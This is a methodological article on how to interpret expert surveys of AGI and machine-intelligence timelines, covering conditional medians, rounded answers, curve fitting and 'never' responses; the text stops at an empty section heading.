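In results published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the same article describes the system as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which could give a different date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they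 do, the median dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

For a single respondent with exactly these beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, because the 50% conditional probability has to be multiplied by 80%. The forecast could easily be misreported as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
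| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Mid-2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The respondent's unconditional median is the year when the conditional CDF reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 answers puts that in mid-2057. The interquartile range also widens. The conditional range is 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. The unconditional range starts in late 2041 and ends when the conditional CDF reaches 93.75%, between 2065 and 2100. If the CDF rises linearly to 100% in 2100, the range ends in about 2091 and spans nearly 50 years.

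The other 20% covers AGI that never arrives, AGI that arrives after 2100, and AGI that arrives earlier but that most panelists refuse to recognize. Anyone who gives the event less than 50% has no unconditional median date before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same two steps for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, so someone with that view has no unconditional median date before the end of 2050, whatever year they name when told to assume that the event happens.

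The HLMI forecast is also conditional, because respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption. But the question does not include a probability for that assumption, so an analyst can't convert 2047 into an unconditional date.

### Why group medians cannot be combined

The calculation that gave mid-2057 works for one person but does not give the panel's unconditional median, because the median of 80% and the median of 2050 may come from different people. In the example below, each of three experts gives the same chance of AGI before 2100 in both cases. The three conditional chances for 2050 are also the same in both cases, but they are distributed differently among the experts.

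| Expert | Before 2100 | Case 1: by 2050, if before 2100 | Case 1: overall | Case 2: by 2050, if before 2100 | Case 2: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Farah | 80% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 72% |
| Gus | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the true median is 10% in one and 47.5% in the other. The analyst has to combine each person's two answers before taking the group's median, which isn't possible with published medians alone.

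The conditional median also gives everyone's date equal weight, so Gus's counts as much as Emil's even though Gus thinks the event will probably not happen.

The conditional dates also leave out disagreement about whether AGI will arrive. An analyst can measure this by treating arrival before 2100 as a yes-or-no event and splitting its variance into individual uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For Emil and Gus, individual uncertainty is 0.104 and disagreement is 0.141, so individual uncertainty accounts for 42% of the total variance (the within share).

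### A checklist for wording

| Point to settle | What the question should specify | How to check that respondents understood |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility or adoption | For feasibility, who could build the system and how soon. ESPAI's 39 task questions specify one of the best-resourced labs, in under a year. For adoption, a share of firms or working hours | Ask whether a system that nobody uses would count |
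| Tasks or occupations | Whether physical work counts, how many tasks or jobs machines must cover, and at what quality and cost | Ask a random half to name the hardest task or job first, and compare the forecasts |
| Conditions | The same assumptions in every version, with a separate question on how likely they are to hold | Ask whether a war or a ban on AI research would change the answer |
| Who resolves it | A named body, a date and a voting rule, with a separate question about the respondent's own view | Ask how likely the body is to judge correctly |
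| Room for "never" | The chance of arrival before an end date, then the year if it arrives, with separate options for "later" and "never" | Show respondents their overall curve and ask whether it looks right |

A pilot survey can include all of these checks. In the main survey, the follow-up questions can go to a random subset of respondents, as long as the subset is large enough to estimate how many people interpret the event in each way and how much forecasts differ between interpretations.

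## Finding and handling rounded answers

Respondents may report their beliefs in round numbers. Someone who thinks HLMI is 18 years away will often write 20, and someone who puts its chance at 37% may write 35%, 40% or even 50%. In the percentiles that AI Impacts published for the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers, 16 of the 18 dates and 16 of the 18 probabilities are multiples of five. If people had no preference for round numbers, only about one in five would be multiples of five.

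### Counting round answers

An analyst can start by counting how many answers to each question fall on round values.

| Round answer | What it may mean | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of 5% or 10% | A belief a few points higher or lower | Compare the count at 30% with the counts at 28%, 29%, 31% and 32% |
| Exactly 50% | An even chance, or "I don't know" | See whether the person wrote 50% for several horizons |
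| Exactly 0% or 100% | Certainty, or something close to it | See whether the person ever wrote 1%, 2%, 98% or 99% |
| 10, 20, 50 or 100 years | A date some years, or decades, to either side | Compare the count at 20 years with the counts at 18, 19, 21 and 22 |

ESPAI asks for a number of years, so its respondents round to waits of 10 or 20 years. When a survey asks for a calendar year, as LEAP did about AGI, analysts should look for rounding to 2030, 2040 and 2050 instead. The difference affects comparisons between repeated surveys. Someone who writes "20 years" in both 2022 and 2023 has moved their forecast from 2042 to 2043, perhaps without thinking about it. Someone who writes "2040" both times has shortened the wait by a year.

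Some of the best evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*, analyzed the seven HRS waves from 2002 to 2014. Answers between 26% and 74% that were not multiples of five, such as 37%, never made up more than 0.2% of the replies to any question. Answers that were not multiples of five were more common near the ends of the scale, where people sometimes answered 1% or 98%.

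### Inferring how each person rounds

Counting round answers shows that people round, but not how far any one answer is from what the person believes. Someone who writes 40% may mean exactly 40% or anything from 35% to 45%. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how much that person rounds. If the answers are all multiples of ten, and at least one is not 0%, 50% or 100%, the analyst infers that the person rounds to the nearest ten and treats 40% as an interval from 35% to 45%.

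Manski and Molinari had only the 2006 wave of the HRS. With seven waves, Giustinelli and her co-authors had an average of 107 answers per person. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. The newer method therefore uses two rounding steps, estimated separately for the middle and the ends. It generally requires two fine answers, rather than one, to assign a fine step.

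Suppose someone answers 5%, 30%, 60% and 85% to four questions about personal finances. Under the 2010 rule, the 5% and 85% imply that she rounds to the nearest five everywhere, so her 30% becomes an interval from 27.5% to 32.5%. Under the newer rule, she rounds to fives near the ends of the scale and to tens in the middle, so 30% becomes 25% to 35%. Giustinelli and colleagues prefer to err toward wide intervals, which make the results vaguer but are less likely to leave out the true belief.

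This method works only if people's rounding habits are fairly stable. Between consecutive waves of the HRS, 41–44% of people stayed in the same rounding category, and about 80% either stayed or moved to an adjacent one. That is reasonably stable, given that each person's category depended on their least rounded answer, so a single unusual answer could change it.

AI surveys collect far fewer answers from each person. An ESPAI respondent who forecasts the automation of four occupations and then the full automation of labor (FAOL) gives about 15 numbers, which are either all dates or all probabilities. For dates, the analyst could infer one rounding step for answers up to about 30 years away and a larger one for later dates. If a person has given too few answers to determine the step, it is safer to assume the larger one.

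### What rounding does to the variance

Suppose everyone rounds a central date to the nearest h years. Each recorded date is then the true one plus an error between −h/2 and h/2. If the true dates are spread smoothly over a range much wider than h, all errors in that interval are about equally common and have almost no correlation with the dates. The errors therefore add their own variance to the variance across respondents. For an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval,

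variance of the error = h²/12

Rounding to the nearest 10 years adds 100/12, or 8.3 squared years, to the variance of the answers. If the variance between forecasters in a large group is 225 squared years, the recorded variance will be about 233, which is less than 4% too high.

The rule fails when h is large compared with the spread. For a normal distribution, it is accurate to within 3% if h is no more than twice the standard deviation. But suppose the standard deviation is only 2.5 years, so the true variance is 6.25, and everyone rounds to the nearest ten. The rule gives a recorded variance of 14.6. If the dates center on 20 years, nearly everyone writes 20, and the recorded variance is actually 4.6. If they center on 25, half write 20 and half write 30, and the recorded variance is 25.

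People also round distant dates more coarsely. The rounding steps in this table are assumptions, but they are plausible for people who give answers of 100 and 500 years.

| Date written | Rounding step | Variance added, in squared years | Variance added, in log years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 20 years | 5 years | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 50 years | 10 years | 8.3 | 0.003 |
| 100 years | 50 years | 208 | 0.02 |
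| 500 years | 100 years | 833 | 0.003 |

The last column applies the same rule to the step divided by the date. In plain years, the error grows about ten thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. In log years, the error is at most 0.02, which is small compared with the disagreement of 0.48 between experts A and B. Rounding is another reason to report the split in log years as well as plain years when a survey covers distant milestones.

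Rounding can change a single respondent's measured uncertainty much more than h²/12 implies. If she rounds to the nearest ten, quartiles of 18, 20 and 22 years all become 20, and her measured uncertainty falls to zero. Quartiles of 14, 20 and 26 become 10, 20 and 30, and her interquartile range grows from 12 years to 20.

These errors do not cancel out when the analyst averages individual variances. Suppose everyone has an interquartile range of 4 years, and the ranges are spread evenly along the scale. After rounding to tens, 60% of respondents have both quartiles on the same date and 40% have them ten years apart. The average width is still 4 years, but variance is proportional to the square of the width, and the average squared width rises from 16 to 40. Measured individual uncertainty is then 2.5 times its true value, although most respondents appear to have none. If instead everyone's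 range runs from 18 to 22, both quartiles round to 20 and measured individual uncertainty is zero. Rounding can therefore raise or lower the within share, and the analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

Rounded probabilities have a different effect from rounded dates. A forecaster who thinks an outlying bin deserves 2% will give it 0% if she rounds to the nearest 5%, which cuts off part of the tail. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, measured this effect in the American and European surveys of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2017. When they took forecasts from people who had not rounded and rounded each probability to a multiple of 5%, the average individual variance fell by 7–11%.

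### Exact 0% and 100% answers

Answers at the ends of the scale cause more trouble than other round numbers. More than 25% of ESPAI respondents gave 100% for retail salespeople by 2073. Some may have been certain, while others may have rounded up from 97% or 99%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 100% corresponds to infinite odds. In an average based on multiplying people's odds (the geometric mean of odds), a single answer of 100% makes the result 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes it 0%. If the answers include both, the average is undefined.

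Suppose 25 of 100 people write 100% for retail salespeople and the other 75 write 80%. The table shows how the averages depend on what the 25 people meant by 100%. The last column is for one respondent who writes 50% for the next 10 years and 100% for the next 50 years, with a lognormal curve through both points.

| What "100%" stands for | Ordinary average | Odds-based average | Standard deviation of the fitted curve |
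|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 84% | 88% | 13.7 years |
| 99.5% | 85% | 91% | 8.4 years |
| 99.99% | 85% | 97% | 5.0 years |
| Exactly 100% | 85% | 100% | No such curve exists |

The curve cannot reach exactly 100% at any finite date, so the analyst has to replace an answer of 100% with a lower number. The difference between 97.5% and 99.99% is unlikely to matter to anyone asking about retail jobs, and the choice barely changes the ordinary average. But the respondent's variance falls by a factor of more than seven between the first row and the third.

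One remedy is to cap extreme answers, for example by changing everything above 99% to 99%. AI Impacts tried several caps for its odds-based averages, but rejected the method for headline results because the choice of cap is subjective and has a large effect. The increment to which a respondent rounds gives a less arbitrary limit. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 100% means a belief of at least 97.5%. This is only a lower bound, so the analyst still has to show results for higher values.

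Software can also round probabilities unevenly. AI Impacts points out that computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one. A probability of one in a billion billion stays distinct from 0, but one minus that probability is rounded to exactly 1. A fitted curve can therefore give an event a false probability of exactly 1 more easily than a false probability of exactly 0.

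An answer of 0% or 100% may not be rounded. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, studied 127 American forecasters who gave probabilities that GDP would fall in the current quarter and in later ones. Their answers of 0% for the current quarter mostly reflected a justified belief that a fall was very unlikely. A table of round answers should therefore list exact 0% and 100% separately from other multiples of five.

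### When 50% means "don't know"

Giustinelli and her co-authors mention two explanations for the many answers of 50% in such surveys. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin suggested in 1999 that some people write 50% to mean that they have no idea. Lillard and Willis conjectured in 2001 that people are unsure of the probability itself and report whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is closest to the value they consider most likely.

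The HRS results suggest that "don't know" explains only some answers of 50%. Answers of exactly 50% made up 34% of responses when the question was whether the stock market would rise over the next year, compared with 15% when it was whether the market would rise by 20%. The second question had fewer respondents, so the two groups may differ. But if people wrote 50% purely out of habit or ignorance, the share should have changed much less.

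In a timeline survey, this problem mainly affects the fixed-years format. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50% in 2023, so a prominent result depends on how 50% answers are interpreted. Someone who answers 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years passes the usual check that probabilities don't fall over time. But taken literally, her answers mean HLMI has no chance of arriving between 10 and 40 years from now, so she more likely means that she doesn't know.

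Answers of 50% raise the within share for the yes-or-no question of whether the milestone arrives by a set year. Suppose half the respondents say 20% and half say 80%. Individual uncertainty is 0.16 and disagreement is 0.09, so the within share is 64%. If a fifth of the respondents, drawn equally from both halves, say 50% instead, individual uncertainty rises to 0.178, disagreement falls to 0.072, and the within share rises to 71%. This increase reflects real uncertainty if those people think the chances are even, but not if they said 50% to avoid giving a view.

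Survey designers can ask anyone who answers 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or whether they can't say. Designers can also change how people enter their answers. *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* cites evidence that sliders produce less bunching at 50% than open responses do. ESPAI respondents type their numbers into text fields.

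### Do people round because they are unsure?

If rounding is a sign of uncertainty, round answers can be used to measure it. Binder (2017), in *Measuring uncertainty based on rounding*, used them to estimate how unsure American consumers have been about inflation since 1978, even though most of the data contain only one number per person. Nearly half of the 219,181 monthly answers she analyzed were multiples of 5%.

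Her method assumes that highly uncertain people choose multiples of five and that less uncertain people may choose any whole number. A forecast of 10% inflation could come from either group, but it probably comes from someone highly uncertain if hardly anyone answers 9% or 11% that month. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, she compared one of her indices with the typical width of the ranges consumers gave in a newer survey, and found a correlation of 0.85. That is encouraging, although the index covered inflation 5 to 10 years ahead and the ranges covered inflation 2 to 3 years ahead.

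The evidence linking rounding to uncertainty is much weaker for professional forecasters. Clements found that 85% of their probabilities of a fall in GDP in the current quarter were multiples of five, as were 88% of those for a year ahead. When he excluded answers of 0%, the share rose from 64% to 83% as the horizon lengthened, which would fit forecasters rounding more when they are less certain. But forecasters who rounded more did not generally give wider distributions for GDP growth. Applying Binder's model to the same probabilities gave some support for a link.

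Glas and Hartmann found that professionals who round state less uncertainty. Rounders spread their probability over about four bins, while non-rounders usually used about twice as many and had about twice the variance. For forecasts a year or more ahead, rounders' errors were also much larger than their stated variances implied, while non-rounders' variances matched their errors better. Rounding can explain only about a fifth of the gap in variance, because artificially rounding the non-rounders' forecasts reduced their variance by at most 11%. The rest must come from other differences between the two groups, which may include how they forecast. In 2008, 79% of respondents to the European survey said their probabilities were based on judgment. That is close to the share who rounded, but the individual answers are not public, so it is not possible to check whether they were the same people.

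Deleting rounded answers from an AI survey is risky, even though Glas and Hartmann suggest it for economic surveys. Most AI researchers have no formal model of when HLMI will arrive, and those who give unrounded answers such as 37% may differ from the rest in many ways. A change in the mix of respondents who round and those who don't can also look like a change in opinion. In the European survey, the share of respondents who did not round rose from about 5–15% in the early years to 30–45% in recent ones, which accounts for part of the trend in average uncertainty.

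Rounding seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. For 22 of the 36 forecasters whom Clements examined individually, rounded probabilities for the current quarter were significantly less accurate than the others. But in his simulations, rounding good forecasts had only a minor effect, so people probably round when they forecast badly for other reasons. Under the h²/12 rule, rounding well-calibrated probabilities to the nearest 10 percentage points adds about 0.1²/12, or 0.0008, to the average Brier score, compared with a score of 0.25 for always saying 50%. Rounding is a much bigger problem for measuring uncertainty than for getting an accurate average forecast.

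### Recomputing the split with intervals

The analyst should first publish how many answers are round for each question and format. She can then infer each person's rounding step and replace every answer with an interval, keeping the person's answers in order so that a 25th percentile never falls after a median. Finally, she looks for the values in those intervals that give the smallest and largest within share.

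In the table, experts A and B hold the same lognormal beliefs as before but round their quartiles. For simplicity, the calculations use each expert's median as the mean and the interquartile range divided by 1.35 as the standard deviation, as for a normal curve. Without rounding, this approximation gives a within share of 47%, close to the exact 49%.

| Rounding | A's quartiles and median | B's quartiles and median | Within share at face value | Possible within share |
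|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5, 8.9, 12.3 | 26, 35.8, 49.2 | 47% | 47% |
| Nearest 5 years | 5, 10, 10 | 25, 35, 50 | 53% | 33–73% |
| Nearest 10 years | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 40, 50 | 33% | 6–73% |

In the last row, each of A's three answers could stand for anything from 5 to 15 years. The within share is smallest if A is certain of 5 years and B has quartiles of 35 and 45 and a median of 45, because this makes the ranges as narrow and the medians as far apart as possible. It is largest if A has quartiles of 5 and 15 and a median of 15, and B has quartiles of 25 and 55 and a median of 35. With answers rounded to tens, either individual uncertainty or disagreement could therefore be the larger part.

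These bounds do not necessarily narrow as a survey grows, because they allow for the possibility that everyone's rounding errors shift the share in the same direction. An analyst who thinks that unlikely can draw a random value from each interval, recompute the share, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results will usually span a much narrower range than the bounds, especially in a large survey. But this method requires an assumption about where beliefs lie within the intervals, and Giustinelli and her co-authors deliberately avoid making one. It is best to publish both ranges and state the assumption behind each.

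Better questions can narrow the bounds further. Manski and Molinari recommend asking respondents how much they rounded and why. *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, by Dovern and Glas, describes a special question about people's reasons for rounding in the Bundesbank's survey of German households. Giustinelli and her co-authors suggest letting people answer with a range if they can't settle on one number. An AI survey could ask a random subset of respondents these questions, especially those who write 50%, 100% or "100 years".

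AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI shows the spread of the raw answers, but it doesn't count round values or recompute any result with intervals. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a check for another AI survey. The ESPAI data and the reanalysis code are public, so an outside researcher could run one.

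## Fitting a distribution to each respondent's answers

Even a respondent who never rounds gives only a few points on her CDF, while her variance depends on the whole curve. Analysts therefore fit a distribution to each person's answers and use its variance. Two curves that match the answers about equally well can have very different variances, so the choice of curve affects the within share.

### What an analyst can do without a curve

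Some surveys report results without fitting a distribution to each respondent's answers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose 2012–13 survey appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked when high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They published the mean, median and standard deviation of the answers at each probability. The standard deviations were 59, 153 and 396 years. These measure how much respondents disagreed at each probability, but not how uncertain each respondent was. The mean dates for 10% and 90% were 2036 and 2183, so respondents' own ranges averaged about 147 years, but a range between two percentiles doesn't determine a variance.

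The gap between a person's 10% and 90% dates can still be used as a simple measure of uncertainty. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used the logarithm of this gap in a regression on a 2018 survey of people attending three AI conferences. They found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were less uncertain than the other attendees. The gap is enough to compare groups, but the law of total variance requires each person's mean and variance.

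Analysts also need curves to combine answers about different years. In ESPAI, some respondents give dates and others give probabilities, and the longest horizon is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. The years also differ between surveys, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 edition and 2043 in the 2023 edition. Fitting a curve to each person's answers gives analysts a probability for any year. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, points out that fitting curves adds assumptions the respondents never made, since they never saw the curves.

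### ESPAI's gamma curves

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers in 2016, and the 2022 and 2023 editions used the same method. A gamma distribution gives a waiting time of t years a density proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

The shape k controls how lopsided the curve is, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The distribution's mean is kθ and its variance is kθ².

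Software finds those values with a least-squares fit. It subtracts the curve's probability from the respondent's at each of the three years, squares the differences, adds them up, and searches for the k and θ that make the total as small as possible.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not through three. Ana, answering in 2026, gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% in 2060, ten years earlier than she said. The least-squares curve misses all three points slightly, with 12% by 2030, 48% by 2040 and 92% by 2070. Its standard deviation is about 16 years.

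A lognormal curve fitted in the same way gives 9%, 51% and 89%. Few people would object to either curve on a chart, but the lognormal's standard deviation is about 25 years, so Ana's variance is two and a half times as large as with the gamma curve.

### Where the gamma curve fails

Ana's answers fit a gamma curve fairly well. To see how the method handled answers that fit less well, Adamczewski ranked the 2023 fits from best to worst and plotted examples from the worse half, mainly for people who gave dates. The median fit was acceptable. In worse fits, the curve tended to match two of the answers closely, or exactly in the worst cases, and miss the third by a wide margin. The missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one.

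One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put the probability at about 99.98%. This raised the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1 and nearly eliminated the one-in-ten chance the respondent had left for the milestone taking longer than 150 years.

Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He notes that the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions. There is little reason, for instance, to suppose that experts think of the waiting time as the sum of many small, independent contributions, which would make a normal distribution a sensible choice.

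### Squared error and log loss

Much of the trouble comes from how the method scores a miss. Let pᵢ be the probability in a respondent's answer i and qᵢ the fitted curve's probability for the same year. ESPAI's method minimizes the squared error:

squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

At the 90% point, a curve that has already reached 100% is wrong by 0.1, so the penalty is only 0.01, however early the curve got there. At the 10% point, a curve that is still at zero is also wrong by 0.1 and gets the same penalty, however late it starts to rise. At the 50% point, the penalty can reach 0.25. Software that minimizes the total penalty will therefore misfit an outer answer before it misfits the middle one.

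Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, also known as cross-entropy:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

When a respondent says 90%, the second term is −0.1 × ln(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. A curve can no longer score well by matching two answers exactly and fitting the third poorly. For example, a curve might give 60% where the respondent said 50%, or 99.98% where the respondent said 90%. Squared error penalizes these two misses of about ten points almost equally. Under log loss, the increase over a perfect match is more than 25 times as large for the second miss.

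In Adamczewski's examples, log loss removed the extreme errors in the odds. For most respondents it made little difference, because the squared-error curve was already close. Log loss spreads the error more sensibly, but the gamma distribution still has only two parameters, so the curve can't exactly match most sets of three answers.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) uses a third measure of error, based on values instead of probabilities. According to an appendix, it minimizes the squared difference between each stated percentile and the fitted curve's value at that percentile. Applied to dates, this would give the latest answers the most influence. A curve that reaches 90% after 60 years instead of 150 is off by 90 years, for a penalty of 8,100, while a curve that reaches 10% after 2 years instead of 10 has a penalty of only 64. Under squared error in probabilities, the first penalty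 would be at most 0.01 and the second at most 0.81. Readers therefore need to know whether analysts applied least squares to values or to probabilities.

### Curves that pass through every answer

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma distribution with what he calls flexible distributions, which are smooth interpolated curves that pass exactly through any number of points. The analyst can set a lower or upper limit on the outcome. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves and analysis code. He also considered the three-parameter generalized gamma, but in his trials even that could not match every set of three answers.

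Switching from squared error to log loss barely changed the aggregate curve, and switching to flexible curves changed it only slightly more. He also tried the Weibull and generalized gamma distributions with both loss functions and got similar results.

The 2018 conference survey, in which all respondents gave dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, provides another check on the fitting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the gamma curves by taking their median. If every curve had passed through its three points, the combined curve would have passed through the median answers, so any difference between the combined curve and those answers should come mainly from the fitting.

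| Milestone | Date | Median answer | Combined gamma curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can do 50% of paid human tasks | 10% likely | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| | 50% likely | 10 years | 11.6 years |
| | 90% likely | 28.5 years | 28.4 years |
| AI systems can do 99% of paid human tasks | 10% likely | 25 years | 22.1 years |
| | 50% likely | 50 years | 50.4 years |
| | 90% likely | 99 years | 96.6 years |

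Most of the dates moved little. The largest proportional change was in the 10% date for the easier milestone, which moved from 5 years to 3.4 years.

Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the poor fits affect the aggregate so little, but he suggests that the many acceptable fits explain it. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year and the rest were right, the mean would be only 1.5 points too high. Any curves that were too low would partly offset that error.

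An individual respondent's variance can still depend heavily on the distribution fitted to their answers. Suppose Hugo gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, 50% within 30 years and 90% within 150 years. He thinks it will probably come soon, but that if it doesn't, it could take a very long time. The least-squares gamma curve matches his first two answers but makes arrival after 70 years almost impossible, and its standard deviation is 9 years. Joining his three answers with straight lines that continue to 100% in year 200 gives a standard deviation of 54 years, and so a variance about 36 times as large.

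In a survey of 1,000 people, replacing Hugo's curve can't move the mean curve by more than a tenth of a percentage point in any year. But suppose 150 of the 1,000 were like Hugo and the rest each had a variance of 400 squared years. Average individual uncertainty would then be about 350 squared years if those 150 were given gamma curves, and about 780 if they were given straight lines.

The aggregate curve is stable, so the headline date read from it is too. Checking whether the within share is also stable requires repeating the comparison on the variances, which Adamczewski's reanalysis does not do.

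### How the tail decides the split

Distributions that match all of a respondent's answers can still differ in variance, because the answers don't cover the tails. For example, if a respondent gives only her quartiles, 10 and 40 years, many families of curves can match both exactly.

For a lognormal curve, the median is the geometric mean of the quartiles, √(10 × 40), or 20 years. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 1.349 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the log waiting time, σ, is ln(40/10) ÷ 1.349, or 1.03. Then

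mean = 20 × e^(σ²/2) = 34 years

standard deviation = 34 × √(e^(σ²) − 1) = 46 years

Engineers often use a Weibull curve to model the time until a part fails. Its CDF is 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^c), and it matches the same quartiles when the shape c is 1.13 and the scale λ is 30 years. Its median is about 22 years, close to the lognormal's, but its standard deviation is only about 25 years.

The table also includes a gamma and a normal curve that pass through the same quartiles. Disagreement stays fixed at 400 squared years, or at 0.48 on the log-year scale, the value for experts A and B, to show how the choice of curve affects the split.

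| Curve | Median | Chance of arrival after 100 years | Standard deviation | Within share, years | Within share, log years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 20 years | 6% | 46 years | 84% | 69% |
| Gamma | 22 years | 2% | 26 years | 63% | 72% |
| Weibull | 22 years | 2% | 25 years | 62% | 73% |
| Normal | 25 years | 0.04% | 22 years | 55% | Undefined |

The respondent put a quarter of her probability after 40 years but did not say how it is spread over those later years. About three quarters of the lognormal's variance comes from the 6% of its probability beyond 100 years, so a within share of 84% mostly reflects how thick a tail the analyst chose.

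Asking for the median as well would barely help, because a respondent who rounds would probably write 20 whether her true median was 20 or 22. Asking for the 90th percentile would help more, since it is 75 years on the lognormal curve and 63 on the Weibull.

In real data, changing the family would also change the disagreement, because it moves people's means. The lognormal's mean is 34 years and the Weibull's is 29. If every respondent's mean rose in that proportion, disagreement would rise from 400 to 560 squared years, and the lognormal's share would be 79% instead of 84%. The gap between the families would be smaller but still large.

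The split depends much less on the choice of distribution family when time is measured in log years, varying by only four points among the three curves for which it can be calculated. Using log years also reverses the order of the curves, because the Weibull gives more probability than the lognormal to the first few years, where logs magnify differences. The early tail therefore matters more than the late tail in log years.

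### What LEAP's and the EEAI survey's curves rule out

LEAP asks only for quartiles, so its variances depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Its analysts fit a beta distribution when the outcome has both a lower and an upper limit, such as a share of working hours, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. They warn that results may be less reliable in the tails because the curves extrapolate beyond the quartiles. They calculated LEAP's published within share of 49% from these fits.

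The danger is smaller for a percentage than for a date. The fitted distribution can't extend past 100%, so no choice of curve can give a few remote outcomes nearly all the variance. For an outcome with no upper limit, such as annual investment in AI, the gamma curve's tail is as much an assumption as it is in ESPAI.

The EEAI survey fits normal distributions to forecasts of quantities such as GDP growth. A normal distribution is symmetric, which may be reasonable for growth in an ordinary year. But it poorly describes the forecast of someone who expects ordinary growth and sees a small chance of an AI boom.

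Suppose an economist gives a 90% chance to growth of around 2% and a 10% chance to growth of around 8%, with a standard deviation of one point in each case. Her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.8%, 2.1% and 5.3%. A normal curve fitted to these percentiles by least squares has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for her actual distribution, so the curve understates her variance by a quarter. It also puts the chance of growth above 8% at about 0.2%, while she puts it at 5%.

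| Curve | Where analysts use it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | ESPAI; LEAP for outcomes with one limit | Two separate peaks; a longer tail toward early dates than late ones; any chance of "never" |
| Beta | LEAP for outcomes with two limits | Two separate peaks, unless they are at the two limits |
| Normal | EEAI survey | Two separate peaks; any skew; a firm lower limit, such as today's date |
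| Flexible | AI Impacts' reanalysis | Little between the answers, but its tails beyond them are still assumptions |

Forecasts about AI can realistically have two peaks. Dana expected either about 20% or about 86% of LEAP's panel to vote for "rapid" progress, but both her quartiles were close to 20%. A beta curve fitted to those quartiles would have a standard deviation of a few points, while the standard deviation of her actual forecast was about 28 points. No single-peaked family would fix this, because the quartiles do not reflect the second peak.

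### Answers of "never"

A curve that must eventually reach 100% cannot represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never arrive. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick a box marked "never" instead of choosing a year up to 5000. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no such box, so they treated any date more than 5,000 years away as "never" and left it out. Of the 164 people who completed their survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. All 15 did so for systems able to do 99% of human tasks, and 5 also did so for systems able to do half of them.

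Leaving these people out removes the most doubtful 9% of the sample from the hardest questions. The results then omit both their uncertainty and their disagreement with everyone else, so the reported spread is too small and the reported dates are too early.

ESPAI keeps answers of "never" but converts them to numbers. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. Neither number is the respondent's own forecast, and its effect on the fitted distribution depends on the fitting method.

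Suppose a respondent says that a milestone is 10% likely in 20 years and 50% likely in 100 years, and writes "never" for 90%, which is entered as 100 million years. The least-squares gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches practical certainty long before 100 million years, so it omits her doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. Its total penalty is only 0.01, and its standard deviation is about 120 years. Under log loss, the same curve would have an enormous penalty, so the software would distort the rest of the curve to allow for an arrival 100 million years away. A flexible curve would pass through all three points exactly, but her variance would then be greater than everyone else's combined.

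Here the better loss function produces a worse result because it gives weight to a made-up number. Asking separately for the chance that the AI never arrives avoids this problem, because the curve then has to fit only the dates the respondent gives assuming it does arrive.

### Bounds without a fixed shape

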